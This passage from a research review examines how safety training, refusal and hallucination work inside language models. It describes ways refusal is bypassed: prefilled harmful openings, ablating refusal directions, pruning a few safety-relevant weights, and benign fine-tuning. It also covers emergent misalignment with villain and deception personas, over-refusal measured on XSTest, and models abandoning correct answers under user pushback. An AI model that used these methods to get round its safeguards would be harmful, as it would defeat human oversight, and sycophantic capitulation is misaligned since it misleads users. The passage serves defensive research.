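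Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on about 30,000 conversations, two-thirds of them harmless, and sampled activations every 25 tokens. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy at an inserted header, but were substantially less accurate at the last token of the answer itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the answer grew longer, the two kinds of conversation became easier to separate at the header and harder at the last token.

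A detector based on the header probe stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples refused 47 to 61 per cent of the time after 500 tokens, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time. Recovery training therefore helped well beyond the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues had used, but its effect weakened with depth.

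These results fit shallow alignment rather well, though they may seem to contradict it. An inserted header makes the next token the first token of a new turn, where safety training has the most influence. The refusal that follows may therefore also be shallow.

The model could be making a new assessment of harm at the header, rather than having tracked harm all along, because attention there can reach the request and everything written since. A long harmful answer is itself strong evidence of harm, which would explain why the probes improved with length. Researchers could test whether the assessment depends on the request or the answer by keeping the answer fixed and changing the request.

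### Losing the assessment or failing to act on it

A model could continue a harmful answer because it has lost its assessment of the request, or because the assessment no longer affects what it writes. Later text can't erase what the model computed at the request's tokens. Information about harm seems to become harder to read at the token the model is writing as the answer goes on, but the model can assemble it again when a header prompts it to, so it still has access to the information it needs.

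With prefilling, the model therefore seems mostly to fail to act on its assessment of harm. The assessment can still have some influence. With Kwon's weaker opening, requests that scored higher for harm were somewhat more likely to end in refusal (AUC 0.63 to 0.72). A stronger opening overwhelmed that influence.

The conclusion doesn't extend to every jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues often couldn't distinguish harmful from harmless conversations using activations immediately after the prompt, whereas Kwon's probes separated them almost perfectly. The results probably differ because Kwon used openly harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues' data included disguised ones. When a request is disguised, as in Haiku's acrostic, the model may not detect the harm until it has written part of the answer.

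### Reasoning models and agents

Prefilling can also stop reasoning models from refusing. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which could give them more chances to notice harm, or more text to stay consistent with. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss fell from nearly 100 to below 10 per cent after a harmful opening of 25 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Inserting a header was less effective at making this model refuse than for most others, yet the probe at the header still detected nearly all the harmful answers. This is the clearest case of a model failing to act on information it has, since it often didn't refuse even with a fresh start. Asking reasoning models whether their previous answer was harmful also worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues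 attribute this to the models' need to write at length before reaching a good conclusion. To find out whether thinking first makes refusals last longer, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without its chain of thought.

An agent works in many steps, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Results from single replies suggest two opposing effects that could influence whether it refuses partway through a task. In many chat formats, a new assistant header follows each tool result, which may give the agent the kind of fresh start that restored refusal in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But the agent's earlier steps also stay in the text and could make it more likely to finish the task, as a prefilled opening does.

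Young's theorem doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it covers only single replies. Young notes that a model can partly comply in one turn and refuse in the next, and that a theory of this would have to determine which turn to attribute the harm to. The harm may also be spread over steps that each look harmless. Starting a new reply then helps only if the model considers those steps together.

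## What does safety training change inside the network?

Safety training could teach a model to refuse while leaving its harmful abilities intact, or it could change the model's existing representations more deeply. In the first case, a small change should expose the harmful abilities, while in the second, refusal should be hard to remove without damaging something else. Researchers can test both ideas by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the chat model developed from it.

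### Harm concepts in base models

Arditi and colleagues measured how closely base models' activations aligned with the refusal directions of the matching chat models. The alignment was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing direction. Since a base model normally just continues the text, this suggests that before safety training the direction represents something closer to harm than to refusal. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) points out that base models do refuse some harmful requests, so the direction might partly represent a prediction that a refusal comes next.

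A missing feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the features an SAE learns depend on its training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on activations from the same model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The SAE trained on web text couldn't rebuild the model's refusal direction from a few features, and its best refusal feature steered the model less well than the direction itself. The SAE trained on chat data found better refusal features. Refusals are probably rare on the web, so an SAE trained on web text gains little from learning a feature for them. Such an SAE may therefore contain few refusal features whether or not chat training created most of the model's refusal behaviour.

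*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives better evidence. In chat models, as in Claude, features for harmful concepts act on later features that produce refusal. The paper also notes that sparse autoencoders trained on base models generally work on chat models. That would be surprising if chat training had replaced the features. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining supplies most harm concepts and chat training connects them to refusal.

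### How preference training reduces toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied an early case of such training in GPT-2 medium, a small model that they taught to avoid toxic language. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Its loss for one pair is

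L = −ln σ(β [ln (P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − ln (P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻))])

P and P₀ are probabilities under the trained and original models, y⁺ is the preferred text, and y⁻ is the rejected text. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the trained model can move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text.

To see what DPO changed, Lee and colleagues split each MLP's output into contributions from single neurons:

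MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

A neuron's key kᵢ determines when it fires, and its value vᵢ is what it writes to the residual stream. Researchers trained a probe for toxicity and found neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the probe, many of which promoted swear words or insults. DPO cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but it barely changed the weights of these neurons or any others. The toxic neurons fired less because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from their keys.

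Suppose a toxic neuron has the key k = (1, 0) and fires with strength k · x when that is positive, where x is the residual stream. At x = (2, 1), it fires with strength 2. If training moves x to (0.5, 1), the neuron fires with strength 0.5 and writes a quarter as much toxicity, even though its weights haven't changed.

Lee and colleagues then amplified the keys of a few toxic neurons, and toxicity returned to 0.458, so the model could still write toxic text. This suggests that training had only reduced the neurons' activation, although the paper describes them as bypassed. In the example, a larger key restores the neuron's strength at (0.5, 1). If training had moved the stream to (−0.5, 1), amplifying the key could not have activated the neuron.

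Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. Doing this for the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral 7B, about 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLPs. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons wrote less along the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Some of the helpful shifts turned down neurons that write toxicity, and others turned up neurons that write against it. Copying all the helpful shifts into the original models reproduced about 85 per cent of DPO's effect in Llama and about 94 per cent in Gemma. In the other two models it exceeded DPO's effect, which was possible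 because the shifts that worked against the effect were left out. The results confirm that each weight hardly changes, but the changes are spread across most of the network.

### A change that responds to harmful requests

A small change to the weights still has to affect harmful requests and leave the others alone. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied how this happens, using an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with an object. Neither makes a request unsafe by itself: "design" is fine with a bicycle but not with a bomb, and a question about the history of bombs is fine too. Small transformers first learned to carry out the operations, and safety training then taught them to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations.

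The researchers subtracted an MLP's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. This difference, ΔW, had almost no effect on safe inputs but a clear effect on unsafe ones. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original weights couldn't produce. Many such directions are available to any change, because an MLP's first matrix expands its input into a larger space, but ordinary fine-tuning used them less than safety training did. Because of ΔW, activations for unsafe inputs formed a separate cluster. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed similar clusters.

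To test whether ΔW caused the separation, they varied its size:

W(α) = W + αΔW

Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters apart. Raising it above 1 made models trained with the weakest method more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting their performance on safe inputs.

Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so ΔW, the weight change from safety training, barely affected them. This may not hold for real models, since Kwon's probes still detected harm in requests that the models went on to answer. Jain and colleagues' training task did less to encourage a representation of harm separate from refusal, because it only required the models to output one token for an unsafe input.

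### How few weights refusal depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that matter for safety in Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much the model's loss on refusals would change if they set a weight w to zero:

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

Removing the highest-scoring weights stopped the refusals but also cut the model's average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the high-scoring weights that did not also matter for ordinary instructions, less than 3 per cent of the total, stopped nearly all refusals and kept accuracy above 0.5.

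Researchers can remove part of refusal fairly cleanly, but many of the weights it depends on are also used for ordinary tasks. And 3 per cent of a 7-billion-weight model is still about 200 million weights. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a failure of safety, so some of those replies may have been useless rather than harmful.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found the same brittleness in a wider set of models. In three of four chat models, removing enough safety neurons to stop at least 85 per cent of refusals reduced accuracy by less than 8 per cent.

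Safety may not have its own region of the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which helpful and harmful fine-tuning change a model's weights. The two sets of directions overlapped strongly, possibly because both kinds of fine-tuning use a general subspace for learning. The paper doesn't rule out that safety occupies a less prominent set of directions. Wei and colleagues, who deliberately avoided the weights most important for ordinary tasks, may have found part of such a set.

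Wei and colleagues' last experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that safety is located in one part of the network. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. After they trained Llama 2 7B on 100 ordinary instructions, it failed to refuse 94 per cent of harmful requests. If refusal depended only on the most safety-relevant weights, freezing them beforehand should have prevented this. But with two-thirds of the weights frozen, the model still failed to refuse 89 per cent of harmful requests.

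Fine-tuning may create new pathways around the old safety mechanism. It might instead leave that mechanism intact and strengthen the model's competing tendency to answer, which 100 examples of helpful answers could easily do. Measuring the refusal signal before and after fine-tuning would help tell these explanations apart.

### How narrow training changes character

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on subjects its training data never mentions. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traces it to features that represent misaligned characters. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, was especially effective for steering models towards or away from misalignment. It could sometimes be used to detect that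 a training run was going wrong before the problem showed in the model's sampled replies.

The OpenAI researchers produced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect answers in many fields and by using reinforcement learning on reasoning models. They also produced it in models without safety training, so it must involve more than the loss of that training.

A toy model shows how a shared feature could spread bad behaviour from code to other topics. Suppose two features push towards bad code, a general "villain" feature with activity 2 and a coding feature with activity 1. Training on bad code raises each feature's weight in proportion to its activity, so one step might add 0.2 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second. The score for bad code then rises by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. On a medical question, where only the villain feature is active, the score for a bad answer still rises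 by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, even though every training example was about code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the persona account in four open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the features come from pretraining, but a match between text and a feature doesn't prove that such text created it.

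Looking for a villain persona inside a model that already behaves like a villain still risks being circular. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reduces this risk by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions. The paper also cites work in which separately trained misaligned models ended up with nearly the same direction.

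Developers can look for such shifts deliberately with persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a written description of a trait. It generates replies with and without the trait and takes the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, as for a refusal direction. Developers can monitor how far activations extend along the resulting vector, or subtract some of it to counteract a change caused by fine-tuning. Later work computed ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality traits, and combined them to control several traits together. However, a difference of means can easily capture writing style along with character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that earlier studies of activations found style and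 character entangled.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, rather than simply making it adopt a worse character. The paper proposes a good test, which is to fine-tune on harmful data while training the model to keep answering questionnaires in each character as before. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift in character would be enough to explain it.

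The OpenAI researchers also reversed the misalignment by fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. If a model learns both villainous and helpful characters in pretraining, a little further training can move it toward either. This is encouraging for repairing misaligned models, but good behaviour may be as easy to undo as bad behaviour.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

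Ordinary chat models have several refusal directions, yet ablating one is often enough to stop them from refusing. Coalson and Hong call this fail-open, because the model complies when part of its safety mechanism fails. They also found that six kinds of jailbreak weakened the usual refusal direction, by up to 83 per cent. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, trains a model to keep refusing when it loses some of its refusal directions.

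The training has up to ten rounds. In each, they search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method. They then ablate it on harmful prompts, together with every direction from earlier rounds:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. The model is trained to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with these directions ablated, so it has to learn another way to refuse. It is also trained, without ablation, to stay close to the original model on 4,700 harmless prompts.

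The table shows the average success rate of the six jailbreaks, and how often the models answered harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous:

| Model | Jailbreak success, before / after | XSTest questions answered, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% / 1.0% | 72% / 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% / 0.5% | 98% / 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% / 1.1% | 98% / 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% / 4.6% | 100% / 76% |
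| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% / 1.1% | 94% / 96% |

Coalson and Hong say that fail-closed training causes minimal over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B. They report that models answered 88.5 per cent of harmless prompts on average, but this includes ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse. On XSTest alone, the average fell from about 92 to 80 per cent, even though the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time against fail-closed training and 2.1 per cent against the best competing defence, which trains against disturbances to a model's activations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the competing defence refused more harmless requests and needed about five times as much computation per training step. Fail-closed training takes roughly twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

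To check whether refusal had become encoded redundantly, the researchers ablated all ten directions in Llama 3. The model gave harmful answers to only 1 per cent of requests, compared with 97 per cent for a version trained by ablating only the newest direction in each round. The difference shows that ablating the whole set during training matters, but the 1 per cent result isn't an independent test of redundancy, because the model had been trained to refuse without those directions.

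A fairer test is to search the finished model for a new direction and ablate that. In Llama 3, this produced harmful answers to 17 per cent of requests, compared with 93 per cent before the training. In the other three models tested, the rate was at most 1.5 per cent. Refusal now depended much less on any one direction. But the last five of Llama 3's ten directions were hardly active on any prompts, so the model probably doesn't have ten working refusal directions. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds trained it to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss.

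The researchers don't claim to fully explain why the method works. They tested only models without reasoning training, and their main tests didn't include the fine-tuning on harmless data that undid refusal in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

Fail-closed training lowered the average rate of harmful answers after a prefilled opening from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent, but Llama 3, the model most resistant to the six jailbreaks, still gave harmful answers at least 83 per cent of the time. Its training had removed refusal directions but had not made it recover from a harmful opening, so it learned several ways to start a refusal but very little about how to return to refusing after such an opening.

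## How does a model decide whether it knows the answer?

Assistants also decline harmless questions when they lack the information to answer them. When this *knowledge refusal* fails, a model may hallucinate, meaning that it produces a fluent but false statement. A network trained to continue text tends to guess. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to name one.

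### Declining by default

In the attribution graph for the first word of that apology, sports features promote the name of a sport, but a stronger pathway leads to the apology through a group of "can't answer" features. These features are normally active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that respond to almost any human-assistant conversation directly activate the "can't answer" features, so declining to answer seems to be Haiku's default.

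When a name is unfamiliar, such as "Michael Batkin", its tokens and a feature for first names activate "unfamiliar name" features, which further promote the "can't answer" features. The "unfamiliar name" features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

To answer anything, Haiku therefore needs a way to turn these features off. Lindsey and colleagues found one by asking the same question about Michael Jordan, which Haiku answered with "Basketball". The main paths for the two questions are:

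Batkin: assistant conversation and unfamiliar name → "can't answer" → apology

Jordan: features for Jordan → "known answer" and "known entity", which inhibit "can't answer" → "Basketball"

Two interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with a word that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make Haiku decline.

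Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an assistant conversation adds 4 to the "can't answer" features, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and full recognition subtracts 8. The model declines if the total is above zero. Batkin's total is 4 + 2 = 6, and Jordan's is 4 − 8 = −4. Activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan raises his total only to −2, so the model still answers.

With these numbers, a strong enough push would succeed, so the real circuit may contain something more. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that the features and connections they found capture only part of the mechanism.

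### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

None of the known-answer features were active on the Batson question. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's had. When the researchers strongly inhibited these known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batson question, the "can't answer" features became less active and Haiku hallucinated.

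In the invented example, weak recognition of Karpathy might subtract 5 from the default of 4, leaving −1. The model then answers, even though the sum doesn't depend on whether it can recall a paper. Knowing an entity is different from knowing the fact asked for, but Haiku's circuit seems to have used the first as a sign of the second. The label "known answer" is therefore too strong, at least in this case. This is also a single hallucination that the researchers traced after it happened, so it doesn't show how many others have the same cause.

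### Finding recognition features in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and reproduced the findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested what each model could recall about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. A lucky guess could still put an entity in the wrong group.

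The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active at the last token of each name. They gave each feature a separation score:

s = f(known) − f(unknown)

Here f is the share of known or unknown entities on which the feature is active. For example, a feature that is active on 190 of 200 known players and 10 of 200 unknown ones scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for players. If it is active on 120 of 200 known songs and 80 of 200 unknown ones, it scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for songs. A second feature might score between 0.65 and 0.70 for all four entity types. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the types, so they would rank the second one higher. To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction.

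The best features came from the middle layers and worked across all four entity types. The top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, unknown-entity features were more active and known-entity features less active, as expected if the features track what the models have learned.

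Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, including many it had answered without steering. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while steering with the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

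The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed, so these results are better evidence of what the direction can do than of how much influence it usually has. The features came from autoencoders trained on the base models. Pretraining apparently taught the models to recognise entities, and chat training then connected this recognition to declining to answer, much as it seems to connect existing concepts of harm to safety refusal.

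Whether a model recognises a name affects how it retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, early attention heads gather information from a name's tokens at the position of the last one, and later heads extract facts from there and move them to where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attended more to entities the model knew. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even when the model knew the entity, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. Failing to recognise a name can therefore make facts about it harder to retrieve.

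*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also connects attention with recall. When a model was fine-tuned on facts it didn't know, its loss of accuracy correlated with changes in its attention to the key entities.

Recognition features can't identify a wrong answer about a familiar film, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty about particular answers. They excluded questions the model declined, then compared its activations just before right and wrong answers. In an older Gemma chat model, the best feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. It also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. The model's activations therefore contain some information about whether its answer will be right, but a single feature captures it imperfectly, and the comparison doesn't show that the model uses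 it.

### How much does familiarity reveal?

The gap between recognising a name and knowing facts is especially clear in Bielik, a family of Polish models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four versions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, with 42 in each group. Probes separated the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly in every version, with AUCs of at least 0.99. Yet the models gave many wrong answers about the famous ones. The table shows how many of the 42 each model described correctly in all five attempts:

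| Model size | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers also failed strict grading because the length limit had cut them off, but many were still wrong under lenient grading, which allowed for such cuts. The models almost never declined to answer, with only two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 answers across all three groups of athletes.

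Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, then studied 12 models, including the newer Gemma 4. Probes could distinguish real from invented entities in every family. In the Polish-adapted families, probe scores also rose with an entity's popularity on Polish Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.10 in a Mistral base model and 0.28 after Polish developers trained it further on Polish text. Familiarity may therefore partly reflect how often a model has read about something, which is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about it.

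Gemma 4 12B was the only model that declined such questions on its own. The largest models from the other three families never declined in 1,600 answers each. Steering Gemma 4 away from familiarity raised refusals of questions about famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Steering it towards familiarity cut refusals of questions about obscure and made-up athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies. Steering along random directions of the same length produced no refusals and damaged the text.

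This result from a newer model strongly supports Ferrando and colleagues' finding, although the test covered only athletes. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to find it, and added it at every token of the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the familiarity Gemma computes when reading a name normally determines whether it declines.

Some evidence suggests that a model doesn't fully decide whether it knows the answer. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted which questions Gemma would decline, although steering along the same direction could control its refusals on all of them. Gemma also declined 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people but only 3 per cent of those about cities, so it seems to have learned to be cautious about biographies in particular.

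Other models vary just as much in how readily they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) divides its models into a group that often declined to describe people they didn't recognise and a group that always produced a confident biography. To decline for the right reason, a model needs both a representation of familiarity and training that connects this representation to declining. Bielik seems to have the representation but lack the training.

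### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, started from wrong answers instead of unfamiliar names. They put general-knowledge questions to six models ten times each. For every model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP's output while the model wrote the words containing the answer:

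contribution = ‖zv‖ / ‖h‖

Here z is the neuron's activation, v is the vector it writes, h is the MLP's whole output, and the bars denote length. A neuron that writes a vector of length 2 into an output of length 50 has a contribution of 0.04. The researchers trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that favored using few neurons. They called the neurons that made a wrong answer more likely *H-Neurons*.

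Classifiers using fewer than one neuron in 2,000 were right about 70 to 84 per cent of answers on the same quiz, compared with 56 to 68 per cent when they used equally many random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, for most models, on questions about invented things. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, accuracy on invented things was only 43 per cent, worse than the 51 per cent for random neurons. Gao and colleagues call their classifiers robust, which overlooks this failure on the kind of question where a familiarity signal should help most.

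Amplifying the H-Neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, misleading documents, a user's mistaken objections and harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore think these neurons produce over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when the answer will be false or unsafe. On this view, a model hallucinates because it is too ready to answer, not only because it misjudges what it knows. In Gemma 3 4B, however, agreement with mistaken objections rose and then fell as amplification increased, so part of the effect could come from disrupting the model. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and chat training had barely changed their weights in most cases, so the signal probably predates that training.

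In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma, and could again predict wrong answers (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). In Gemma, the AUC was 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for general knowledge and 0.63 for questions people had typed into a search engine.

The interventions were much less convincing. Suppressing nine H-Neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on general knowledge from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2. In MedGemma, suppression lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Cavus and colleagues take these differences to confirm that the neurons have a causal effect. But suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should, if anything, raise accuracy. They graded refusals as wrong, so accuracy doesn't show whether some false answers became refusals. They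 also didn't test whether suppression damaged the model's other abilities.

They also found that the neurons weren't unique. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, none was selected for all three sets, and 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. If two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, a classifier penalized for each neuron it uses will keep one of them, and a slightly different sample of questions can change which one. A classifier trained on general knowledge still had an AUC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, so the signal was shared more widely than the selected neurons. The neurons are useful for detecting errors, but calling them *the* hallucination neurons suggests a more specific mechanism than the evidence supports.

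Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for SAE features instead of neurons in Gemma 2 9B. They measured how far the features' activity was from its average on factual answers, and found that the gap between false and factual answers grew most in the later layers. They describe this as a phase transition, like a sudden change between physical states. Within those layers, they scored each feature by how much it promoted the wrong answer over the right one:

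C = a d · (u(wrong) − u(right))

Here a is the feature's activity, d is its direction, and each u is the vector the model uses to score a possible next token. The 100 highest-scoring features, out of 131,072, were used to train a classifier.

Chen and colleagues call the method causal, but its three stages measure activity, estimate direct effects on the output and train a probe, without intervening on the features. A feature that represents a particular wrong answer could also score highly. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a feature for Sydney will promote the error, but the same feature will help the model answer correctly when someone asks where the Opera House is. Averaging scores over many questions reduces this problem, but a feature can still help to write a false answer without having caused the model to guess.

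### Hallucinations without an unfamiliar name

Many false answers concern things the model recognises. It may give the wrong date for a famous battle or credit a footballer with a teammate's trophy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A detector based on those states could therefore miss a confident error built from real associations. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another failure, in which models hallucinate on questions whose answers they can decode. Recognition doesn't explain this failure either, because the model already has the information it needs to answer correctly.

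Misleading patterns in training data can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. In experiments in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), models trained on data with strong spurious correlations declined fewer questions about unknown people and hallucinated instead. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the training data came from one city, a model could say that an unknown person with that surname came from there too, because the pattern makes an answer seem available.

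Some errors don't depend on recalling facts about an entity. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the cosine of a large number, and it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. They found no sign of a real calculation in the attribution graph, which suggested that Haiku had guessed. A model can also recognise the people and places in a problem, know every fact it needs, and still combine those facts wrongly. Stating something the model represents as false is a different problem.

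When a model summarises or answers questions about a supplied text, recognising the subject doesn't show whether its output is accurate. If a user supplies a letter that says what sport Michael Batkin plays, the model can answer correctly without having come across him before. If a letter about Michael Jordan's business doesn't mention sport, a summary that adds basketball is unsupported, even though the fact is true. Recognising Jordan could make that error more likely, and to catch it the model would have to compare its summary with the letter.

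## What happens inside a model that agrees with a user's mistake?

A model can agree with a user's mistake even when it had the right answer, whereas a model that hallucinates about an unfamiliar name never had it. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user objects that it's Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. The objection may have stopped the model from retrieving "Canberra", or the model may still represent "Sydney" as wrong and agree anyway. In the second case, a detector could find in the model's activations that "Sydney" is represented as wrong, even though the reply says it's right.

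### Heads that respond to a challenge

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B questions, then replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2 13B admitted a mistake almost every time and abandoned 81 per cent of its correct answers.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a component's direct effect on the model's output. They replaced one head's output with its output from a prompt in which the user accepted the answer, kept every other component's output unchanged, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from "Apologies" towards "Yes". Only about 4 per cent of the heads had a noticeable effect. Just before the reply, the 64 most influential heads gave the user's challenge an average attention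 score of 0.46, compared with 0.15 for other heads.

The researchers replaced the influential heads' outputs with their averages from unchallenging prompts. Apologies fell from 100 to 18 per cent, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30 per cent to 40 or 44 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The model could still produce some of the correct answers it had been abandoning. But the researchers selected these heads for their effect on the first word of the reply, so the heads might mainly trigger an apology, after which changing the answer is the most consistent way to continue. A prefilled opening leads to a harmful answer in much the same way.

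After training only those 64 heads, the model kept 87 per cent of its correct answers when challenged, up from 19 per cent. Training the whole model raised the figure to 84 per cent but cut accuracy on school maths problems from 34 to 25 per cent, a drop that the selective training avoided. Training 64 random heads raised it to 74 per cent on average, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right heads. The selective training also transferred poorly to questions of opinion, on which the model sided with the user 81 per cent of the time, down from 83.

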